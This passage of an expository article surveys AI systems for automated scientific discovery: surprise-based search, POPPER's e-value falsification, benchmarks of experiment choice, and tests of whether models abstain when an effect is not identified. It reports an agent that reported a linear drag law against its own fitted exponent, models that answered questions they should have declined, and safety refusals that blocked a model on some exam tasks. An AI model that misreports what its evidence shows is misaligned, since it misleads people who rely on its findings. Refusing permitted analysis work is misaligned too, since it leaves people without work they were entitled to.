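AutoDiscovery measures surprise against a language model's answers, which may be a poor guide to what scientists know. It would count a textbook fact as surprising if the model had not learned it. Agarwal and colleagues accept this. They say they aim to expand the model's own knowledge, which they expect to catch up with people's. The student teams found that, on 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations, about half of the system's hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing. They blamed the mismatch between the simulated numbers and the real-world measurements the system uses to judge surprise. On real reactor measurements, the system produced about 15 leads that might be worth following.

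The original system also didn't take its earlier findings into account when it measured surprise. If it had just found that richer families in a dataset had fewer children, it could still count the same pattern among better-educated families as a full surprise. A follow-up paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), gave the language model up to 25 similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, and some new ones appeared. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings bore on a smaller share of the surprises they checked, 25 to 30 percent.

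Rewarding the search only for surprises that remained after this update made almost no difference to how many of them it found. Changing which hypotheses the system tested did help. It now skips a hypothesis if earlier findings already shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, and it prefers hypotheses unlike those it has tested. Together these changes raised the number of surprises that remained after the update by about 31 percent. This is still a count of one language model's surprises, so the increase shows that the search repeats itself less, but it doesn't show whether the findings matter more to scientists.

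### Refutation with a limited error rate

Automated systems that try many analyses produce false positives, just as psychologists do. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent when no real effects exist. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed a system called POPPER to control the false positive rate.

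A user gives POPPER a claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune system protein). POPPER then tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate it. One language-model agent works out what should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70's activity is uncorrelated with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A language model checks that this implication follows, and another agent runs the analysis, which produces a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no correlation.

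POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, which in the published example is

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the e-values together. An e-value works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet returns at most a dollar on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps reinvesting it therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 dollars. If POPPER accepts a claim only when the product reaches 10, it will accept at most 10 percent of false claims, and it can stop or continue after any test without breaking that limit.

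For ZAP70, the first test found nothing (p = 1), which cut the running product of evidence from 1 to 0.5. The second test (p = 0.0088) raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the later total implies that POPPER halved the product again. The fourth (p = 0.00047) raised it to 30.78, and POPPER accepted the claim.

On three sets of claims, POPPER accepted 8 to 10 percent of the false ones and 58 to 64 percent of the true ones. Combining the p-values with Fisher's older method meant that 17 to 31 percent of the false claims were accepted. Without the relevance check, POPPER accepted about a third of the false claims about genes. Nine computational biologists had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The language model also mattered a great deal. With the small Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false claims in one set.

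The guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis implies what POPPER tests. Suppose a user claims that the protein causes the illness, and POPPER tests whether illness is equally common in the high and low groups. The hospital's records give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ and an e-value of more than 10¹⁸. But the groups would differ just as much under model B, where the null hypothesis is true, so POPPER would accept a false causal claim.

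Huang and colleagues ask the design agent to consider causality, but their measured error rates could not reveal errors caused by confounding. To create false claims for the test, they shuffled the columns of each dataset, which removes confounded associations along with all the others. POPPER also departs a little from Popper's advice, because it tries to refute the null hypothesis, whereas Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theory. In the hospital example, following Popper would mean looking for a result that model A rules out and model B allows.

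### When noise looks informative

A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good experiment if it misjudges how reliable the experiment is. Suppose a faulty diagnostic test makes the hospital's trial come out positive half the time, whichever model is true, but the system still uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first trial moves its probability for model A from 50 percent to either 90 or 10 percent, and it records 0.53 bits of surprise in either case. Three such trials have a one in four chance of all agreeing, and if they do, the system will assign a probability of more than 99.8 percent to a model picked by chance.

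Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the researcher's model of the experiment matches reality, and say that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Statisticians have proposed several ways to handle inaccurate models. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for experiments that remain informative in a worst case. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) updates beliefs with a loss function instead of the usual probability of the data. Its designs perform about as well as standard ones when the model is right and tend to do better when it is wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) argues that an experiment should also resemble the cases in which people will use the results and not magnify the model's errors.

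Repeating the trial is a simpler protection. If the researchers ran the faulty trial ten times and got five positive results, they would have good reason to distrust it, since that result has a probability of only about 0.0015 under either model.

### Hypotheses nobody listed

Researchers can calculate information gain only over the hypotheses they have listed. If the hospital's researchers list only models A and B, the calculation won't lead them to an experiment that tests model C, in which the illness raises the protein.

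*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how this can make a search worse than random. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to discover an equation by choosing inputs and measuring the output. The output followed a smooth curve except for a narrow peak, which covered 7 percent of one input's range and was missing from the starting data. In each of 12 rounds, the models saw their best equations so far, proposed new ones and chose two points to measure.

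Points chosen at random would have landed in the peak region in 82 percent of trials. Sonnet's points did so in 19 of 32 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol's in only one. Sonnet found the right equation in seven trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. Before any measurement landed in the peak, the BIC ranking favoured smooth curves, because a peak added parameters without improving the fit. These curves agreed across the gap where the peak was hidden. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring close to where its leading curves disagreed most, but even there they typically differed by only 0.68 standard deviations of the noise. If two such curves were equally likely, one measurement would provide about 0.08 bits of information about which was right.

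A proper calculation of expected information gain would have shown how little information those measurements could provide, but it would not have favored the gap, since no equation on the list had a peak there. Cang suggests spreading the early measurements across the widest gaps, then concentrating on anything unusual. Repeatedly measuring the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials, although the input to search was specified in advance. Follow-up measurements also mattered. Sonnet succeeded in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions inside the peak, including some from an additional set of runs.

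*Model Discovery Agent* lets the list grow. When the predictions of the system's best model differ too much from its experimental results, a language model proposes new candidates, often by modifying old ones. In three illustrative chemical reactions, after 15 experiments, the system had recovered one rate law exactly and found another with some unnecessary factors. For the third, it chose a curve that levels off, although the true rate keeps rising with concentration. The system also has to wait for a prediction to fail before it adds candidates, and in Cang's task no prediction would have failed clearly until a measurement landed near the peak.

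### Progress without a change of belief

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress". Beliefs may change a lot because of noise, a faulty test, or dropping a theory that was right, and they may change only a little when a researcher makes real progress by noticing that no existing theory explains an odd result. The paper's objective, epistemic gain, consists of better-supported beliefs about the existing hypotheses and a clearer idea of what remains unexplained.

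Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses written as runnable programs. After each experiment, it runs every hypothesis on all the data so far and records which results support it and which conflict with it. A language model then updates each hypothesis's probability and notes the unexplained results. To add a hypothesis, the model proposes four candidates and picks one based on its fit to the evidence and the new direction it opens. Before submitting an answer, the model has to review the whole tree and may run more experiments.

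The researchers compared EpiCompass with three other methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Hypothesis Search picks the best of several candidates, and an adapted version of POPPER tries to refute the current hypothesis before submission. The table gives the percentage of hidden laws that each method recovered under the same experimental limits. The physics laws are altered versions of real ones, and the chemistry laws describe enzyme reactions.

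| Task and language model | ReAct | Hypothesis Search | POPPER (adapted) | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Physics, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Physics, Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Chemistry, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
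| Chemistry, Muse Glimmer 30B | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass did best in every row. Attempted refutation alone helped in some cases but seriously hurt performance in one, perhaps because a badly designed test can make a system abandon a correct law. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates from EpiCompass, its chemistry score with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 79.0 to 67.9. With the updates, agents less often kept a belief after recognizing evidence against it, but their exploration of new ideas improved less.

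On a third benchmark, which simulates worlds with unfamiliar physics, Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error with EpiCompass was a tenth of its error with ReAct, but its explanations scored slightly lower (0.506 against 0.539). A language model judges epistemic gain, rather than a formula calculating it as a number, so the objective still depends partly on the model's judgment of its own progress. Running every hypothesis on the recorded data keeps that judgment closer to the evidence. All three benchmarks let the system experiment freely on a simulation with a known answer, which makes them much easier to learn from than a hospital's records.

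### How well current models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently language models choose experiments in machine-learning research. In each of eight tasks, the tested model described experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialized processor. If a model needed 10 hours to match a result that took an expert 20, it counted as twice as efficient as the expert.

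Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models also seem to be getting better at identifying which experiments they can skip. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation.

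The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. One variant of Opus 5.0, which had to keep thinking while experiments ran, often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions in advance, a practice in line with Mayo's standard. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

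TasteVal's tasks come with a clear score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare under equal conditions. With only four tasks, the drop is also not statistically significant.

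The benchmark also takes the research problem as given. Expected information gain is similarly limited, because it counts a bit about a trivial question as much as a bit about a cure unless somebody decides which questions matter. Current models appear weaker at that decision. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

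## Does accurate prediction show that the mechanism was found?

When a system has predicted well for a long time and in many different conditions, people naturally conclude that it has found something real. An accidental regularity should eventually break, and a system that relied on one would then make mistakes. This argument is about systems that keep succeeding as conditions change, so Models A and B of the thousand patients, which give the same forecasts for patients at the same hospitals, don't refute it.

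A theorem supports the view that accurate prediction shows the mechanism was found. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result holds for any agent design and training method. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

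### How good decisions reveal a causal model

The theorem is about an agent that observes some of the variables in its environment and then makes a decision. A utility function scores the decision, for example with 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible average score:

regret = average score of the best policy − average score of the agent's policy

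Richens and Everitt then change the environment. They may fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no, and they may apply a change only with some probability. The agent knows the change but cannot retrain. Their proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions alone, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

The hospital shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a typical patient is ill, and knows that somebody has raised every patient's protein level. In model A, where the protein causes the illness, 80 percent of patients would be ill. In model B, where an infection causes both, 60 percent would. The best forecast is "ill" in either case. Now suppose that a random fraction q of the patients also receive a cure. The chance of illness becomes

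model A: (1 − q) × 0.8

model B: (1 − q) × 0.6

and the best forecast switches to "healthy" when that chance falls below one half. This happens at q = 0.375 in model A and at about q = 0.167 in model B. Anyone who knows where the forecaster switches can therefore work out the illness rate it is relying on, although it only ever answers "ill" or "healthy".

If a forecaster has a little regret, its model can be recovered only approximately. For example, if it may lose up to 2 percentage points of accuracy, it could switch under model A anywhere between q = 0.3625 and q = 0.3875, which puts the illness rate between 78 and 82 percent. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, although weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make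 good decisions under all these changes.

If they are right, nobody has to choose between a competent black box and an understandable theory, because people could in principle extract a causal model from any controller that is robust enough. In this sense, an agent has "learned" a causal model if its decisions contain the same information as one, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a causal graph.

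The proof needs several assumptions. The environment's variables must include all the common causes, although the agent need not observe them. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, so the proof covers forecasts but not a robot that adds lysine to yeast. Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend it. They also exclude a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average. The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment, including any that nobody measures.

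### Why held-out records are not enough

All the changes in the theorem are interventions. Held-out records from the same hospitals contain none of these interventions, so a perfect score on them shows only that the system predicts accurately when nothing changes. The theorem does not apply to a system tested only on such records.

It even gives a reason to expect such a system to fail elsewhere. Suppose somebody lowers every patient's protein level. Under model A, 40 percent of patients would be ill, so the best forecast is "healthy". Under model B, 60 percent would be ill, so the best forecast is "ill". The records fit both models equally well, so a system trained on them could easily choose the wrong forecast and be right for 40 percent of patients instead of 60 percent.

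Richens and Everitt apply the same reasoning to machine learning in general. When the data and assumptions do not identify the mechanism, no training method can guarantee good predictions under all interventions.

Confirming that a system has low regret under all these changes is also difficult in practice, because somebody would have to make them, including changes to an infection that nobody has measured. The results of those experiments would reveal the causal model even without the system.

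Accurate prediction under a smaller range of interventions is still some evidence that a model has captured the mechanism. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned some of the causal relationships, but not as many. *Model Discovery Agent* reports that its models predicted the results of new interventions well on simple problems from psychology to ecology. That is better evidence of a mechanism than any score on held-out observations, and how much better depends on which variables the experimenters changed.

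### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could predict the motion of the planets before they knew the mechanism behind it. Kepler could forecast the planets' positions from their elliptical orbits. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explained much else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems not used in training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Even 100 time steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

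They then gave the network the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits and trained it to fill in the rest. A network that had organized its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed few examples, but its answers were poor. After repeating the exercise with thousands of simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would reproduce the network's answers. Newton's law is

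F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network the force at two moments in each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and got another wrong formula.

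Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games until they nearly always predicted a legal next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept what they needed to predict moves and lost the rest. What they learned was still useful for another task. A transformer that had learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that had not.

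A follow-up study traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it never learned an accurate map of space, which it would need to calculate distances. They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. The table shows how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from inside the networks, where 1 is perfect:

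| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force | Prediction of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 | More accurate |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 | Less accurate |

A network given 100 positions apparently fitted an ellipse to them and extended it, as Kepler might have done. A network given two positions calculated something very close to Newton's force. The first network predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have selected the network that represented the force less well.

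The choice would matter if a rocket pushed the planet onto a new orbit. Most of the 100 positions would then belong to the old ellipse. Any two positions after the push would be enough to calculate the next one from the force. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to do better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they present this expectation as speculation.

Their result also depended on already knowing the answer. They limited the network to two positions because Newton's law needs no more than that, and they looked inside it for a force because they knew it was there. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, likewise treats constraining a scientific model as a separate step from building and interpreting it. For an unknown law, researchers would have to find the right constraint without a known answer to check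 it against.

### Scoring prediction and mechanism separately

Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on orbits. An agent that can write code and fit equations might do better, but it has probably also read about Newton, so a correct answer could come from memory. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, dealt with this by changing the laws. The benchmark, called Synthetic Universes, simulates familiar physical systems alongside altered versions:

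| World | Familiar law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force proportional to stretch | Force proportional to stretch^1.3 |
| Gravity | Force proportional to 1/r² | Force proportional to 1/r^2.3 |
| Drag | Force proportional to speed | Force proportional to speed^1.6 |
| Pendulum | Pull proportional to sin θ | Pull proportional to sin θ × (1 + 0.4\|θ\|) |

Two other kinds of world involve conserved quantities and interactions between variables. In each trial, the coding agent Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names, analysed it in Python and reported an equation.

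Chauhan graded each equation twice. For prediction, a program used it to continue the observed trajectory and to forecast a new one with different starting conditions. The equation passed if its error, on a standardized scale, stayed within 0.10 both times. For mechanism, another program compared the equation with the true law over a fixed range of values. Twenty trials produced an equation that the programs could read:

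| | Mechanism found | Mechanism missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction passed | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction failed | 3 | 7 |

The agent found the mechanism in 4 of the 10 trials that passed on prediction and in 3 of the 10 that failed. In this small sample, accurate predictions were almost no guide to whether the agent had found the mechanism. Two of the four trials that succeeded on both counts came from worlds with familiar laws. Excluding those two trials, the agent found the mechanism in 2 of the 8 that passed on prediction and 3 of the 10 that failed.

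Most of the accurate predictions from wrong laws came from the drag trials. All five passed the prediction test, but only one recovered the altered law. Drag slows every moving object, and trajectories under different drag laws can look much alike. In one of the other four trials, the agent fitted an equation with a free exponent and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported the familiar linear law because that was simpler, despite the evidence from its own fit. The linear law still passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 on the continued trajectory and 0.084 on the new one.

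In a pendulum trial, the agent reported that the pull was proportional to the angle, and its prediction errors were below 0.01. That law is a good approximation for small swings, but it failed the mechanism check, which covered a wider range of angles.

In the gravity trials, by contrast, the agent recovered an exponent near 2.3 in four of five trials, but only one of the five passed the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small numerical errors built up over several orbits. For instance, if a slightly wrong coefficient made each predicted orbit take 1 percent too long, the predicted planet would be about 36 degrees behind after ten orbits, even with the right exponent.

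The altered exponent is easy to detect because it changes the shape of the orbit. Under an inverse-square force, a planet comes closest to its sun at the same point on every orbit. With an exponent of 2.3, each closest approach on a nearly circular orbit is about 70 degrees further around than the last. In one trial, the agent used this drift to reject Newton's law.

These results are preliminary. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, all with one agent. One run ended in a technical failure and two produced unreadable equations. Only two completed runs used familiar laws, far too few to show whether altering a law made the agent's task harder. One of the six good forecasts with a wrong mechanism came from a faulty conserved-quantity world, which had a conserved quantity that its designer had not intended.

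Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the observations in each world were enough to distinguish the familiar law from the altered one. By Bayes's rule, an agent that starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of linear drag should switch only when the data are more than 99 times as probable under the altered law. An agent that keeps the familiar law may therefore be favouring it too strongly, or the data may be too weak for any agent to get a full score. Chauhan plans to separate these explanations by keeping the law fixed and giving the agent more informative data, such as wider swings of the spring. The existing trials show that an agent can predict accurately without finding the mechanism, and can find the mechanism without predicting accurately, but they don't show how often either happens.

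### Predicting the effect of switching off a gene

Biologists can test predictions against real interventions. They can switch off a gene in many cells (a perturbation) and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. Several groups have trained large neural networks, known as foundation models, on data from millions of cells. One use of these models is to predict the effects of perturbations nobody has tried.

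Richens and Everitt's argument implies that accurately predicting the effects of gene perturbations should be better evidence that a model has found a mechanism than accurately predicting held-out observations. But deep-learning models have often failed to outperform very simple methods at this task. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with simple methods, and none of the seven outperformed them. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, reported a simple method that outperformed the leading deep-learning models.

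One of the simple methods in *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, predicts the average activity across all perturbed cells, whichever gene the biologists switched off. It did about as well as three established prediction programs, although it contains no information about what any particular gene does.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the normal activity of different genes has a variance of 1, and switching off one gene shifts the others by amounts with a variance of only 0.01. Suppose also that 80 percent of the variance in those shifts is the same whichever gene is off, perhaps because any damage puts the cell under stress. If these parts are independent of one another, two guesses that ignore the gene's identity would score as follows:

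| Guess | What it is compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Activity after the perturbation | 0.995 |
| The average change from other perturbations | The change in activity | 0.89 |
| The average change from other perturbations | The part of the change specific to this gene | 0 |

Only the comparison in the last row tests whether a model knows what this gene does.

Real models show a similar gap. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models it tested could approximate overall gene activity after a perturbation, but the changes they predicted correlated only modestly with the real ones. The best model also depended on the measure. In one dataset, models that used written descriptions of what genes do were especially good at predicting the most affected genes, while another model, CellPLM,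 better captured the broad shift across all genes.

*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports the same pattern in a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. Biologists still disagree about how to interpret such comparisons. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

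This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to agents with low regret across a wide range of interventions. But it means that even a test set made entirely of interventions can reward a model that has no mechanism, if most of the score comes from predicting what all the interventions have in common.

### Which test sets can separate mechanisms

A test set can separate two mechanisms only if their predictions for it differ by more than the noise and the error that the scoring allows. Held-out data from the same source cannot separate mechanisms that imply the same distribution, as models A and B do. If the distributions differ slightly, as they do for the two drag laws, held-out data could separate the mechanisms in principle, but a generous pass mark may hide the difference.

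New conditions help if they reach the region where the mechanisms predict different results. Starting the drag experiment at ten times the speed would multiply the force by 10 under the linear law and by about 40 under the altered one. If a pendulum were pushed nearly to the top, the restoring force would be almost zero under the true law but at its strongest under the law the agent reported. New starting conditions close to the old ones are much less useful, even if no program has been given them before.

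Data from a different place can distinguish between mechanisms without an intervention. Suppose a second hospital has the infection in 10 percent of its patients instead of half. If model A is true, 80 percent of its high-protein patients and 40 percent of its low-protein patients should still be ill. If model B is true, the figures fall to 40 and 23 percent. Such a drop would count against model A, although it could also occur because the second hospital's patients are younger or healthier in other ways. If the infection were equally common at both hospitals, the comparison would not distinguish the models.

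Interventions are the most reliable way to separate causal models, but each one separates only some of them. Model C, in which the illness raises the protein, shows why one trial may not be enough:

| Test | Model A: protein causes illness | Model B: infection causes both | Model C: illness raises protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records: ill among high / low protein | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% |
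| Lower everyone's protein: patients ill | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Cure the illness but leave any infection: patients with high protein | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the hospital lowers everyone's protein and 60 percent of patients are ill, it can reject model A. A system using either model B or model C would have predicted that result exactly. To find out which is right, the hospital would have to cure the illness and see whether the protein falls.

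## Do current systems notice when the evidence cannot support a conclusion?

The system that studied the thousand patients could have reported that their records were not enough to determine what lowering the protein would do. If capable AI agents already recognize when evidence is insufficient and say so, their builders have less need for objectives that discourage unsupported claims. Several research groups tested this in 2026, and their results vary widely by model and type of task.

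### An exam with hidden causal models

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests twelve AI models on causal data analysis. To make a question, its software draws a causal graph, turns it into the equations of a structural causal model and uses them to generate a table of data. A language model then writes a story that describes the graph, and an automatic check compares the story with the graph. The model being tested gets the story and the table but not the equations. Because the researchers have the equations, they know the right answer to every question, including whether an effect is identified. When it is not, the right answer is to abstain.

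In one story, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating. A farmer irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and the ground under the field lets water through. Irrigation washes soil away. Permeable ground also reduces erosion directly, because less water runs off the surface. Nobody has measured how permeable each field is. The agent has to say which variables a researcher must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion, or declare that the effect is not identified.

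The agent starts by working out the graph from the story:

subsidy → irrigation → erosion

irrigation ← permeability → erosion

Permeability is a confounder, and the agent cannot adjust for it because it is not in the data.

The subsidy gets around this for only some of the fields. It affects erosion only through irrigation, so it is what economists call an instrument. Comparing fields with large and small subsidies shows what irrigation does on the fields where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision. Here, all of those fields have permeable ground. Farmers never irrigate the others, so the data don't show what irrigation would do there, and the average effect over all fields could be almost anything. The right answer is that the average effect is not identified.

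A researcher could still get a number by assuming that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Reporting the number with that assumption would be reasonable, although the exam's scoring counts that answer as wrong. An agent that reports only the number makes a claim the evidence doesn't support.

### Reading the graph and knowing when to abstain

The first step was to write down the graph that a story described, and the models did this perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts across 17 tasks. They differed much more in deciding whether an effect was identified, and pass rates on these questions ranged from 38 to 100 percent in the exam's more realistic version.

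The most common reasoning error was to claim that the effect was identified when the graph did not support this, usually because the story contained an instrument. Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92 percent of the time on another kind of graph that leaves the effect unidentified, so most of them can abstain. When a story contains an instrument, they seem to apply the standard method without checking that it answers the question.

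Leban and colleagues set two exams, and every model took each of them three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in a mix based partly on published research. The hard exam has 200, concentrates on identification and effect estimates, and makes most of the measurements very noisy. In this table of seven of the models, the first figure in each cell is for the realistic exam and the second for the hard one:

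| Model | Pass rate (%) | Answered but should have abstained (%) | Abstained but should have answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 / 90.4 | 4.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 / 85.4 | 47.9 / 14.7 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 / 83.9 | 48.0 / 8.8 | 3.9 / 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 / 69.0 | 21.8 / 10.5 | 5.7 / 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 / 65.2 | 39.6 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 12.4 |
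| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 / 64.5 | 38.8 / 48.3 | 2.0 / 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 / 47.4 | 65.2 / 44.6 | 5.7 / 20.2 |

The pass rate covers questions with a right-or-wrong answer. The last two columns are percentages of the questions on which the model either should have abstained or did abstain. The realistic exam has only 16 questions that call for abstaining, so its figures are rough. Claude Fable 5.1's figures on that exam are also too low, because safety refusals stopped it from doing some tasks. The hard exam leaves out stories that had triggered a refusal.

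GPT-6 Astra did far better than the other systems at declining unanswerable questions. On the hard exam, it never answered in the 168 cases where it should have declined. Nearly all its failures on that exam were wrong answers to answerable questions.

The form of the question made a large difference for some models. On hard-exam questions about how to identify an effect, Claude Opus 4.8 was right about abstaining 88 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent on questions that called for an estimate of an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 79 to 36 percent. Users of an automated science system will more often ask it for an estimate, so a model that can explain identification when asked may still fail to apply it.

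Telling a model to abstain more often would not fix this, because weaker models also abstain when the evidence does support a conclusion. An effect can sometimes be identified despite a hidden common cause, because the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate step that the hidden cause does not affect. A researcher can then estimate the treatment's effect on that step and the step's effect on the outcome, and combine the two. The hard exam has 30 tasks built on this structure. GPT-6 Astra passed 87 percent of the right-or-wrong questions in these tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83 percent, but the average for all twelve models was 41 percent, and Gemma 4 26B passed only 4 percent. The weaker models may abstain as soon as they detect a hidden common cause.

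They are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. On the hard exam, Gemma 4 26B answered 75 percent of the right-or-wrong questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 32 percent correctly all three times. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 95 and 87 percent.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A model can correctly judge that an effect is identified and still give a confidence interval that is too narrow. About 95 percent of a model's 95 percent confidence intervals should contain the true value, but on both exams fewer did. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow to reach the true value. Interval coverage was the weakest area for every model, and it is why GPT-6 Astra ranked only fourth overall on the hard exam despite having the best pass rate.

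In one task, whether a case received the treatment depended almost entirely on a confounder. The half of the cases with the lowest confounder values were all treated, and the tenth with the highest values were all untreated. The true effect was 0.42, but reasonable ways of adjusting for the confounder gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82 because the data had so few comparable treated and untreated cases. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41 on its first attempt, 0.20 on its second and 0.82 on its third, and the intervals for the last two estimates did not contain the true effect. Someone who ran it only once would have had no warning that the answer depended on which method it happened to choose.

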